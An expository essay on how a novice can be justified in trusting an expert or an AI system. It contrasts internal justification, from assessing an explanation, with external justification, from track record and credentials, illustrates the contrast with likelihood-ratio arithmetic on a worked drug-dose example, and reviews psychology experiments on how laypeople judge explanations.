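# Internal and external justification for trusting experts and AI systems

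## Two kinds of reason for trusting someone who knows more

People rely on others who know more than they do to tell them, for example, that a lump is benign or that a bridge will carry a lorry. They now rely on AI systems in the same way. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, ask what entitles someone to believe a claim they cannot check. Broadly, the justification can come from the explanation given with the claim or from facts about its source, such as how often it has been right before or who is paying for the answer.

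Elizabeth Seger's Cambridge dissertation, *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, describes a physician who outlines a cancer treatment to a patient and then tries to explain how she settled on it, down to the doses and their timing. It is not clear how this helps the patient justify his belief that she is right. If she keeps the explanation short, he has little more than her word. If she gives it in full, with true premises that lead step by step to her conclusion, it is strong evidence, but he would probably need much of her training to recognise it as such. Seger calls such a relationship "epistemically imbalanced", meaning that the source can use capacities, resources and ways of reasoning to reach conclusions that the other party could not reach, reproduce or (in some cases) even understand alone. She considers the relation between an AI system and its user imbalanced in the same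 way, and uses the human case as a model for it.

She asks how a novice can come to have justification for believing an expert *while remaining a novice*. The qualification matters because the patient could in principle go to medical school, but not before his treatment starts on Monday.

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any case of one person telling another that something is so, in or out of court. A belief is justified when there are good enough grounds for holding it, though it may still be false. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, counts someone as a novice if he has no opinions in a domain, or none he is confident enough in to judge the experts by. An expert, for Goldman, has an extensive body of true beliefs in the domain and the skill to answer new questions in it. Being an expert is different from having a reputation as one, and the patient sees only the reputation.

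Philosophers dispute the definition of "expert", but a source need not be an expert to be worth believing. Grundmann, in *Experts*, objects to definitions in terms of true belief with the case of Max, who can't do advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend. Whenever someone asks Max a question, he asks the friend and passes on the answer. Max has a reliable supply of true mathematical beliefs but is plainly not a mathematician, so Grundmann looks instead to the evidence a person holds and their skill in reasoning from it. Max would still be a good source for someone who only wants the right answer.

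### Internal and external justification

Internal justification is a reason to believe a claim based on assessing the content of the explanation for it. External justification is a reason based on facts about the claim's source, such as track record, credentials, interests or the agreement of others.

Suppose the physician tells the patient that she set his dose at a certain number of milligrams per kilogram of body weight. He knows his weight, does the multiplication and gets the same dose. This gives him a little internal justification, because he has checked her arithmetic, but he still has no idea whether that number of milligrams per kilogram is right. Now suppose he learns that patients with his cancer have done unusually well on the treatments she chose for them. This gives him external justification, which would be just as good if she had explained nothing.

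Both kinds of reason go beyond what philosophers usually consider when they write about testimony. The core cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* involve one speaker who utters one sentence and has no special expertise on the matter. The hearer therefore has neither several assertions that might support each other nor a second speaker who might corroborate the first. The patient is better placed because he can look for internal justification in a whole explanation and for external justification by asking a second oncologist.

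The patient may also have some reason for trust before he does either. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, whose views Goldman discusses, hold that a speaker's bare assertion gives the hearer some reason to accept it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker's reliability. If they are right, the patient starts with a modest entitlement that is neither internal nor external justification in the sense above. But this entitlement gives him limited guidance. Goldman imagines a stranger in the street stating a sophisticated piece of mathematics. Whether to believe it depends a good deal on whether the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. And if two oncologists recommend incompatible treatments, the entitlement supports both equally, so it doesn't help the patient choose between them.

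Other authors draw similar, but not identical, distinctions under other names. Hardwig, discussed below, contrasts having evidence for a claim with having good reasons to think that somebody else has it. Writers on AI distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic trust. Hila (2025), writing about what people learn from language models, describes "internalist" justification as a robust standard of rationality and "externalist" justification as a reliable mechanism for passing on knowledge. From here on, "internal" and "external" have only the two meanings given above.

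### Internalism and externalism are a different matter

Hila's terms "internal" and "external" come from an older debate in epistemology, and the shared wording can cause confusion. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, typically by reflection. Externalists deny this. Their debate is about the believer's relation to the grounds of the belief, regardless of whether those grounds concern an explanation or the person who gave it.

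One well-known position that usually goes with internalism is the evidentialism of Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, who hold that the quality of the believer's evidence settles whether a belief has justification. On the externalist side stand the process reliabilists, for whom a belief has justification if the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows that it does. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, applies reliabilism to trust. Trust, in his account, is a disposition to believe what a source asserts without inferring it from anything one believes about the source. It can ground knowledge so long as it discriminates between sources and responds to defeaters. (A defeater is a piece of information that removes or weakens the support a reason gives to a conclusion; news that the physician had forged her degree would be one.)

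The two distinctions cut across each other, as a few variations on the patient example show. The physician's good track record is a clear case of external justification. In one version, the patient has read the figures and can cite them. He has access to his reason, and internalists and externalists can agree that it supports his belief. In another version, the record is just as good but he has never seen it. He grew up in a town with excellent doctors, learned to believe them, and would stop if he noticed signs of incompetence. A reliabilist such as Kappel can say that his belief is still justified. An internalist will ask what reason he has access to, and will not count figures he has never seen.

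A person can also have an internal justification that he can no longer access. Suppose the patient is a retired pharmacologist who worked through the whole case for the drug ten years ago, found it sound, and has since forgotten every step. His confidence still comes from his assessment of the content. Philosophers disagree about him, again because they disagree about whether justification requires access.

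We can study how novices should judge experts without settling any of this, and Goldman deliberately stays neutral. He does point out that a hearer choosing between rival speakers cannot appeal to justification that only the speakers have. The hearer can use only what is available to him, including what the speakers tell him. So a track record that the patient cannot find out about may bear on whether his belief is well founded, but it cannot help him decide whether to sign the consent form.

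### Hardwig's argument

The modern discussion starts from Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig describes a layperson who has not carried out the inquiry that supports the expert's claim, is not competent to do so, and perhaps lacks the talent to become competent. When the expert presents the evidence, the layperson cannot assess it and may not understand it. Hardwig uses himself as an example. After a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus", he doubts that he could ever obtain the evidence for his own belief in relativity.

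Such a person can still have good reasons to believe that the *expert* has good reasons. Hardwig argues that this must be enough to make the person's own belief rational, since otherwise a very large share of what people believe in any complex culture would be irrational, and that share would grow as the culture learned more. He also concludes that if the patient objects to the treatment, he may have to accept that his objection is not a good one, "even though it still seems good to ...", because only someone with the physician's training can tell. Thinking for himself about the dose would make his belief less reliable.

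The one large exception is that the patient can rationally refuse to defer if he has external reasons for distrust, such as grounds to think that the physician is lying, is covering for a colleague, or has a stake in the outcome. Hardwig notes that attacks on the person do far more damage here than they would between two physicians. A colleague who suspects bias can test the argument, but the patient can't, so if his external justification is defeated, he may have no reason left to trust the physician.

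The experts are in much the same position. Hardwig describes a physics experiment on the lifetimes of charmed particles, reported in a paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. No single person could have done the work, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. They were all experimentalists, so they could not have made the revisions to theory that the result might call for. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously" or the community knows and its individual members do not. The cancer physician presumably did not run the drug trials either, so when the patient believes her, he is also relying on many people she has never met.

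In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig emphasized character. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, quotes him as calling the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Hardwig also calls trust blind in the 1991 paper, though Goldman observes that he first writes "at least partially blind" and then drops the "partially". The qualifier seems worth keeping, because the patient who cannot see the physician's reasons, or cannot tell whether they are good, may still be able to see something relevant about the physician. Goldman replies that novices can sometimes have reasons of their own for rating one expert above another.

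In the 1991 paper, Hardwig defends the principle that if one person knows that another knows something, then the first person knows it too. He treats this as controversial, but Kappel shows that, some qualifications aside, it follows from two widely accepted assumptions: that whatever anyone knows is true, and that people know what follows from things they know when they also know that it follows. Suppose the patient knows that the physician knows that the drug works. He also knows that if she knows it, then it is true. So he knows that the drug works. The difficulty is that he must first know, or at least have good reason to believe, that she knows, and her explanation will not show him that if he cannot assess it. Kappel adds that members of large scientific collaborations often lack sufficient evidence that their colleagues have done their parts properly, and he thinks they have to rely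 on trust there.

### The likelihood ratio

Hardwig claims that the layperson's reasons are not *evidence* for the expert's claim, only evidence that the expert knows what she is talking about. This looks wrong, or at least depends heavily on what "evidence" means, and Hardwig grants that the dispute turns on that meaning. The medical case for the drug is no stronger once the patient has heard of it, but the patient now has more reason to believe that the drug works. In probability theory, evidence supports a claim if the evidence is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, and the physician's word meets that definition.

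The likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Goldman uses this likelihood ratio to work out how much an expert's opinion should change a novice's confidence in a claim. By Bayes' theorem, the novice's new odds for the claim should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

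In an example with invented numbers, a patient thinks before seeing his physician that there is a 25% chance that a certain drug is the best one for him, which is odds of 1 to 3. The physician recommends this drug to 90% of the patients for whom it is best and to 10% of those for whom it is not, so her recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Multiplying the patient's odds by 9 gives 9 to 3, so he should now put the chance at 75%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 400 patients like him, the drug is best for 100. She recommends it to 90 of those and to 30 of the other 300, so 90 of her 120 recommendations are right.

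If the manufacturer were paying her and she recommended the drug to 90% of patients regardless of what they needed, the ratio would be 1 and he should stay at 25%. She might use the same words in both cases. The difference is a fact about her, which he can use only if he has some justified belief about how often she gets such things right.

The same calculation applies to explanations. Suppose the patient finds the physician's account of her choice convincing, but would find such an account convincing eight times in ten whether the choice was right or wrong. The ratio is again 1, so the account has given him no internal justification, however good it was. A second oncologist who heard such accounts might be convinced eight times in ten when the choice was right but only two times in ten when it was wrong, which would make her ratio 4.

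## Why a novice cannot easily check an expert's explanation

An argument justifies someone in believing its conclusion only if they are justified in believing its premises and in believing that the premises strongly support the conclusion. Goldman calls this "direct argumentative justification", and it is the complete form of internal justification. The physician's explanation can help the patient get closer to it by pointing out things that he can then see are true. But if he accepts her premises only because she asserts them, he is still taking her word for the conclusion.

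Goldman separates this from the case of a hearer who watches two experts argue and infers from their performance that one knows more. That hearer's reason is external because he has learned something about a person. A later section covers this case.

### A drug dose, step by step

Suppose the physician prescribes 70 mg a day of a certain drug (the drug and the numbers are invented) and gives the patient her full reasoning:

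1. He weighs 70 kg.
2. The standard dose is 2 mg per kg per day, which makes 140 mg for him.
3. His kidneys clear the drug from his blood at half the normal rate.
4. The drug leaves the body only through the kidneys.
5. When the body clears a drug at half the normal rate, half the dose produces the same average concentration in the blood.

So the patient should take 70 mg. He can confirm his weight, the multiplication and the halving. Goldman says a novice usually lacks some or all of the premises, the ability to judge how well they support the conclusion, and knowledge of the defeaters that might bear on the argument. The patient would need these to check the rest of the explanation.

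The patient can now recite the premises, but he is justified in believing very few of them. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to assess them. The statement about the patient's weight is exoteric, but nearly everything else on the list is esoteric for him. Goldman presumes that esoteric statements make up a "hefty portion" of the premises and intermediate steps in an expert's argument.

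A statement can be esoteric in two ways. The novice may not understand it, typically because of its technical vocabulary, or he may understand it and still be unable to tell whether it is true. Hardwig reports having both problems. He cannot read the books that support his belief in relativity. He thinks he could understand studies of how mass media affect voters, but he doesn't know enough about social science methods to judge whether the studies are any good. Most of the physician's argument is like the voter studies. "The standard dose is 2 mg per kg" contains no difficult words, but the patient still cannot tell whether it is true. Plain language does not make him better able to assess the claim, although it may well make him *feel* that he can judge the argument.

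Whether a statement is esoteric also depends on a person's place and time. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. An ordinary person in the year 2000 could only guess whether it is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see for themselves. Likewise, the patient may find out in a month whether he tolerates the drug, but that does not help him assess the explanation when he hears it.

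Even true premises may not support the conclusion. Suppose the physician leaves out premise 4, and the drug in fact leaves the body half through the kidneys and half through the liver. The patient's liver works normally, so his body clears the drug at three quarters of the normal rate (a half from the liver and a quarter from the kidneys), and the right dose is 105 mg. Every premise she stated is still true, and together they still seem to support a dose of 70 mg. To notice the gap, the patient would have to know to ask whether the liver also clears the drug.

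Defeaters are harder still to check, because they do not appear in the argument. The patient might be taking a painkiller that slows the kidneys further, in which case 70 mg would be too much. If he has heard of this effect and raises it, the physician may answer that the laboratory measured his kidney function while he was already taking the painkiller, so premise 3 allows for it. Goldman calls such an answer a "defeater-defeater". A specialist knows many of these objections and replies, and can run through them quickly. If the patient can think of no objection, that is poor evidence that there is none, since he probably would not have thought of one even if it existed.

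### The dilemma of detail

Seger describes a dilemma in *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*. If an explanation is detailed enough to be strong evidence, the novice probably lacks the expertise to recognise it as such. A physician could respond by simplifying, telling her patient that the usual dose at his weight is 140 mg, but that she has halved it because his kidneys are working at half speed. The patient can follow this explanation, but it is unclear whether it still supports a dose of 70 mg.

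The short explanation does this less well than the full version because it omits the premise that rules out 105. A physician who had forgotten about the liver would give exactly the same short explanation as one who had checked that the liver plays no part. The explanation's likelihood ratio between those two cases is therefore 1, so even the most careful patient cannot tell from it which physician they have. The full version would have let the patient tell, but only if they already knew how the drug leaves the body.

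The physician can leave out the derivation of premise 5 without harm, since this patient could not have followed it anyway. A simplified explanation is still useful as evidence if it keeps the steps where a mistaken physician would say something different and the listener can assess those steps. Meeting both conditions is hard because a competent physician will usually have caught the mistakes a layperson could see, so those that remain will mostly be in the esoteric parts.

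The short version still lets the patient catch a wrong weight. He also learns what the dose depends on, so if a later test shows that his kidneys have recovered, he knows to ask whether the dose should go up. These benefits give physicians a good practical reason to explain themselves, but the reason would be just as good if the patient had no doubts about the dose.

The explanation also may not describe how the physician reached her decision. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites evidence that experts in many domains decide well but explain their decisions with after-the-fact rationalisations, and treats this as a normal feature of expertise. This hardly matters to a hearer who can assess the argument, because true premises that support 70 mg still support it even if the physician chose the dose by habit and worked out the reasons when asked. The patient cannot assess most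 of the argument, so he may want to treat the explanation as a sign that she thought carefully about his case. A rationalisation is a weaker sign of that.

### What it is worth to be convinced

How much does a novice lose by being unable to tell good explanations from bad ones? Suppose he thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, a prior probability of 0.5, and then hears an explanation for it. Suppose also that he finds 90% of correct explanations convincing, and 80% of incorrect ones. If this explanation convinces him, his new probability should be

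$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

In a pile of 200 explanations, half of them correct, an expert finds 90% of the correct ones convincing and 10% of the incorrect ones. That makes 100 convincing explanations, of which 90 are correct, so finding an explanation convincing should raise the expert's confidence that it is correct from 0.5 to 0.9. A novice finds 170 convincing, of which 90 are correct, so the novice's confidence should rise only to about 0.53.

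The novice and the expert are equally good at accepting correct explanations. They differ only in how well they reject incorrect ones, as the table shows for both and for some hearers in between.

| Share of incorrect explanations that convince the hearer | Likelihood ratio of being convinced | Probability after being convinced |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.125 | 0.53 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 2.25 | 0.69 |
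| 20% | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.90 |

These percentages are made up, and the next section covers experiments on how laypeople judge explanations. But the arithmetic shows how overestimating his own discernment can mislead a novice. Being convinced may feel much the same to him as to the expert. If he therefore treats his conviction as worth 0.9, he will be far too confident, because in this example 47% of the explanations that convince him are wrong.

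The novice learns more when an explanation fails to convince him than when it succeeds. He finds 10 of the 100 correct explanations unconvincing, and 20 of the 100 incorrect ones. So his confidence that an explanation is correct should fall from 0.5 to about 0.33 if it fails to convince him, but rise only to 0.53 if it does convince him.

### Explaining as a search for common ground

If the physician saw that her first explanation had lost the patient, she could try another. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model this process and argue that it can fail even when both people are honest and motivated, communicate perfectly, and have knowledge in common. In one of their examples, an engineer explains a diagnostic system to a doctor. The system uses random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. The engineer could make this clear by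 comparing it to the doctor's own habit of seeking second opinions, but she may start with the mathematics instead and run out of time before the comparison occurs to her.

In the model, each person's knowledge is a network of concepts, with links between those that fit together. The explainer's network has $N_R$ concepts. The hearer has $N_K$ of these but lacks the target concept, which the explainer wants to convey. To explain the target, the explainer must find a shared concept and a path of links from it to the target. Neither person can see the other's network, so the explainer tries one concept at a time and finds out whether the hearer has it. Success brings a fixed benefit, and each attempt reduces the net benefit. Both people know how large the explainer's network is, but not how much of it they share or which parts.

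Truong and colleagues analyse the case in which every concept in the explainer's network links to every other, so that any shared concept will do. They also assume that the hearer accepts any path, however long. The expected number of attempts is then

$$E(T) = \frac{N_R}{N_K + 1}$$

If two people share 2 out of 300 concepts, finding a shared one takes 100 attempts on average. It takes about 27 if they share 10, and about 10 if they share 30. The first few shared concepts save the most time.

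They may not search for that long, however. Each failed attempt is evidence that they have less in common than they thought, and they stop once another attempt is no longer worth the effort. Suppose they begin by thinking every amount of overlap, from none to all, is equally likely. The first attempt then has a 1/2 chance of success. If it fails, the next has a 1/3 chance, then 1/4, and so on. (Truong and colleagues print a slightly different expression for the second attempt, apparently because of an algebra slip, but it also approaches 1/3 for large networks.) If an attempt is worth the effort only when its chance of success is at least 1/30, they should give up after 29 failures. If they in fact share 10 of the 300 concepts, about 35% of the time they will give up without finding any of the 10. So it can be rational to stop explaining even though a workable explanation exists, which is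 the paper's main result.

This result depends on the two people being unsure how much they share. If they knew that they shared exactly 10 concepts, each failure would raise the chance that the next attempt succeeds, because fewer possibilities would remain. If each attempt took effort worth a thirtieth of the benefit of success, it would be worth searching until they succeeded, so they would always succeed. Truong and colleagues find something similar in their simulations, where confidence about the size of the overlap makes the search last longer.

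The result also depends on the explainer searching blindly. A real physician knows that nearly every adult understands body weight and that few understand drug clearance, and she can ask the patient what he does for a living. The paper makes the search harder by relaxing the assumption that every concept links to every other, but it never models an explainer who has some idea of where to look. It suggests that more knowledgeable explainers have a harder time, but this assumes that the overlap stays fixed as the explainer's network grows. If the network doubles from 300 to 600 concepts and the overlap doubles from 10 to 20, the expected number of attempts rises only from 27 to 29.

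The model is too generous in another respect, because it counts an explanation as successful when the hearer accepts each link in the path on the explainer's say-so. A patient who did this would have a connected story about his dose but no direct argumentative justification for it, since he could not assess the links. The model therefore covers how an explanation is conveyed, but not how the hearer could check it.

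Truong and colleagues conclude that trust "may be permanently necessary" for using complex AI systems. The model shows that people can run out of time to explain something even under favourable conditions, but "permanently" seems too strong, because people in the model who keep trying always find a shared concept if there is one. Quicker attempts and better guesses about the hearer would both make failure rarer, and the paper does not measure how rare it is now.

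### What a novice can still check

A patient who knows no pharmacology can notice that his physician has used someone else's weight to calculate his dose, or that she has said the liver plays no part in clearing the drug and then adjusted the dose because of his liver. He needs only logic and facts available to non-experts to catch such errors, and a single one can defeat an otherwise sophisticated argument.

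Suppose that a quarter of the incorrect explanations in the table that would have convinced him contain a fault of this kind, and that by reading carefully he catches them all without rejecting any more correct ones. The share of incorrect explanations that convince him falls from 80% to 60%, so an explanation that convinces him now has a 0.60 probability of being correct. The probability for one that doesn't convince him falls to 0.20, since he now rejects 40 incorrect explanations for every 10 correct ones. Careful reading is therefore a fairly good way to find reasons for distrust, but it does much less to show that an explanation in which he finds no fault is right.

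A quarter may be about right for a careless amateur, but it is probably much too high for a specialist who has made a mistake in pharmacology. Hardwig thinks he might expose a few quacks and incompetents by asking the right questions, "but only the more obvious ones". A novice can also see a contradiction where there is none. When the physician says that painkillers slow the kidneys but does not adjust for the patient's painkiller, she seems to contradict herself until the novice learns when the laboratory took the measurement.

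Another objection is that judging an answer may take less expertise than finding one, so a patient who could never have worked out the dose could perhaps recognise the better of two. But comparing explanations does not by itself help him much if he is like the novice from the table, who finds 90% of correct explanations and 80% of incorrect ones convincing. Suppose two physicians recommend different doses, one of them right, and each explains her choice to him. If his reactions to the two are independent, both convince him 72% of the time, only the right one 18% of the time, and only the wrong one 8% of the time. If he tosses a coin when both or neither convince him, he picks the right dose 55% of the time, compared with 90% for the expert from the table.

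The patient may gain more from what the physicians say about each other. If the second remarks that half of the drug leaves through the liver, the patient has heard a defeater he would not have thought of. Goldman warns that the first physician will often dispute such a point, and that the novice is badly placed to judge who is right. Even so, the disagreement has narrowed from the right dose to one factual question about the liver, which the patient may be able to answer.

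Almost anyone can check the answers to some problems, however hard they were to find, and a later section discusses ways to make more explanations this easy to check. Most drug doses are harder to check. A hospital pharmacist might check in two minutes a dose that took the physician half an hour to settle, because she knows what the physician knows. A patient without her training couldn't check it that quickly.

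The novice could acquire some expertise. Goldman assumes that time, cost or ability will keep him a novice until he has to decide. That is a fair assumption about medical school, but expertise comes in degrees, and a patient can look up how a particular drug leaves the body without medical training. A patient who has managed his own diabetes for thirty years may judge a change in his insulin very well. On narrow questions, learning can probably give a novice much of the ability he lacks to check an explanation, perhaps moving him several rows down the table. However, much of what he learns will itself be testimony. The patient who finds the answer about the liver in a reference book now relies on the book for that fact instead of his physician. This can be an improvement, since many pharmacologists will have read the book, but that is an external reason to trust it.

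Nobody can learn enough to check everything. Hardwig accepts that he could stop depending on some experts and, with enough talent, on any given one. But he thinks that if he tried to do this with every expert, his beliefs would be "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational". Willard's *Authority* (1990) likewise rejects the demand that individuals master complex fields as an answer to their dependence on authority.

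Hardwig also opposes the compromise of reading up a little and then making one's own diagnosis. He quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch on a layman who gains access to an observatory and would probably wreck the instruments before making any observations. If he made one that contradicted the astronomers, he could rightly assume that he had made a mistake, as students do in a laboratory. Much the same applies to a patient who calculates his own dose after an evening's reading. If he gets 105 mg where the physician wrote 70, he has probably missed something, and he would be sensible to ask her about the liver.

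## How laypeople in fact judge explanations

The previous section's calculations used a hypothetical novice. Psychologists have tested real laypeople, but their experiments mostly measure how satisfied people feel with an explanation, how well they think they understand it, or how confident they are in the claim. Few experiments check whether people end up believing the right thing. Someone who is too easily satisfied might still choose the right answer, so findings about satisfaction are weaker evidence about accuracy than they may seem.

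### Overrating one's own understanding

Rozenblit and Keil published the best-known experiments on this in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to rate their understanding on a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. Psychologists call this the "illusion of explanatory depth".

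People were less prone to overrate their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so this isn't just general overconfidence. One plausible reason is that people can quickly check whether they know a capital by trying to recall it, but find out whether they understand a zipper only if they try to explain it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests another reason, that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. A patient who knows when to take his tablets could likewise think he knows how the drug works.

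Later studies found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts too. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) looked for it in children, testing 48 each from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers et al. (2023) found that explaining one thing also exposes the illusion about something unrelated. This suggests that trying to explain something makes people more modest about their understanding in general, as well as showing them particular gaps.

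These experiments compare two of a person's own ratings, whereas the international survey *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* compared such ratings with test answers. Over 70% of respondents said they could explain climate change, but only 41% chose, from three options, the account that scientists most widely accept. Over 70% also said they could explain healthy nutrition, and at least 63% chose correctly. The gap therefore varies a lot by topic. It would probably be wider if respondents had to produce the explanation themselves.

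People can also feel that they understand something without hearing any explanation of it. *You Understand, So I Understand* (Jones, 2018) describes experiments in which Sloman and Rabb gave people news briefs about supposedly new discoveries, such as glowing rocks. Participants who read that scientists understood the phenomenon rated their *own* understanding higher, unless they also read that the information was classified. In Jones's own experiment, telling people that scientists understood a finding made it seem more believable, and it affected their sense of understanding most when the source was of low quality. So if a physician tells her patient that researchers know exactly how a drug works, he may feel that he knows it too, even though he has only learned a fact about other people, which is at best external justification.

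### Neuroscience that explains nothing

Irrelevant details can make an explanation more satisfying to people. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and others published three experiments in which people rated explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view, and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which restates the finding. Some participants read one of these explanations with an added remark that brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain why the curse happens.

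*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience to an explanation raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations but not the experts', and it made the experts less satisfied with good ones.

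The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, so people may have preferred them for their length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested this by padding some explanations and trimming others. Their 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers rated explanations from −3 to +3. Neuroscience raised ratings by about 0.23 points and length by about 0.22, and the two effects were independent. In another of their experiments, with 159 people, plain references to the brain raised ratings as much as technical terms did.

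Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with a total of 13,088 participants and found that adding neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings by an average of 0.25 standard deviations, a small effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an explanation with neuroscience would be higher than one of an explanation without it about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if neuroscience had no effect. The true average may be smaller, since they found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Results also vary so much between studies that the effect in a new one could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations.

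Irrelevant neuroscience had a larger effect when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they judged how convincing the material was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. It therefore seems to change how people feel about an explanation more than what they decide. Brain images have less effect than text. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) tested an earlier claim that a brain image makes the information beside it more credible, and found little or no effect in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people.

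People's existing beliefs can also affect how they judge explanations. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports two experiments in which people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Readers thought the study was sound when its result agreed with their views and faulted the same study when it did not. But as Weisberg and colleagues point out, the experiments included no version without neuroscience, so readers might have treated any other kind of study the same way.

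Other things besides neuroscience can make an explanation more satisfying without making it better. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists research in which people preferred explanations that were longer, cited more causes, or added an empty label for the thing being explained. A physician who tells a tired patient that he has "idiopathic fatigue" gives him such a label, since "idiopathic" means that the cause is unknown.

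### Easy texts and hard testimony

The previous section suggested that plain language may make a patient feel able to judge an argument that he still cannot assess. Scharrer and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*. Non-experts read arguments for causal claims about medicine, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place. Judging either version reliably would have required expertise. Those who read the easy version agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgment, and felt less need to consult an expert. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* reviews the research on this "easiness effect" and reports that several studies found each of these results.

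Both versions argued for the same claims, so better support for the easy version's claims cannot explain the extra agreement. If the claims were true, the easy version moved its readers towards the truth, so the extra agreement does not show that they judged worse. Some extra confidence may be reasonable, since a reader who can follow an argument has a better chance of noticing a contradiction in it. But familiar words did not help readers find out whether the premises were true, which an expert could have told them. If the same happens in the clinic, a patient given the physician's short explanation of his dose may be less inclined to ask a second oncologist, even though the short version gives him less to check.

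Testimony that is hard to follow seems to have the opposite effect. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, found that mock jurors relied more on an expert's credentials when the testimony was complex. This fits Petty and Cacioppo's "elaboration likelihood model" of persuasion. As Jones summarises it, people who are motivated and able to think about a message attend to the information that bears on their decision, while others rely on "peripheral cues", such as how much an estate agent smiles. In a 1981 experiment, an argument's source (a university publication or a high school student's essay) mattered less when people were thinking hard about the argument.

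The distinction between central and peripheral information differs from the one between internal and external justification. Jones contrasts the estate agent's smile with the number of homes she has sold. Her sales are a track record, and so external, but they are obviously relevant. Relying on credentials when testimony is too hard to assess can be reasonable, and Hardwig would say it is often rational. The problem is that people seem to decide whether they need credentials by how hard the testimony is to follow, rather than by how much of it they can check. A juror who knows no pharmacology has as much reason to ask about the witness's credentials after one plain sentence about a standard dose as after an hour of testimony on drug clearance.

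### What an explanation does for the speaker

Most of the explanations so far have come without a speaker. Tešić and Hahn (2023) added one in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*. In one of five scenarios, Dave tells Jimmy that the Black Death subsided mostly through the use of quarantines. Some participants read only this claim, while others also read Dave's explanation that people kept away from infected individuals, rats and fleas, that the uninfected left home only when necessary, and that those with money fled to the country. Participants rated their confidence in the claim from 0% to 100%. The table gives the averages across all five scenarios.

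| Experiment | Participants | Speaker | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | None | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 52 | Varied by scenario | 51.0% | 61.7% |
| 3 | 121 (about half rated confidence) | Varied by scenario | 53.8% | 69.6% |
| 4 | 161 | Non-expert | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 161 | Expert | 67.3% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 959 | Non-expert | 49.0% | 60.3% |
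| 5 | 959 | Expert | 64.8% | 70.0% |

Dave's explanation describes what people did to avoid infection but gives no evidence that this ended the plague. Someone who was wrong about how the plague ended could have given the same explanation. Even so, people in earlier research rated its quality 5.9 out of 7 on average.

The explanations also made the speakers seem more reliable. In Experiment 2, the average reliability rating was 45% without an explanation and 58% with one. People's ratings of the speaker and of the claim were strongly correlated (0.7), so they might have copied one answer into the other. In Experiment 3, each person therefore answered only one of the two questions. The average reliability rating still rose with an explanation, from 53% to 63%.

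Tešić and Hahn estimate from Experiment 2 that about 90% of the explanation's effect on confidence came from changing how reliable people thought the speaker was. Some caution is needed because the estimate is based on 52 people, who may also have trusted the speaker more because they already found his claim plausible. Experiment 3 suggests that this happens. In a scenario about vaccines, 11 of the 30 people who rated a speaker's reliability without seeing an explanation wrote that the claim agreed with what they already knew. They rated the speaker's reliability at 86% on average.

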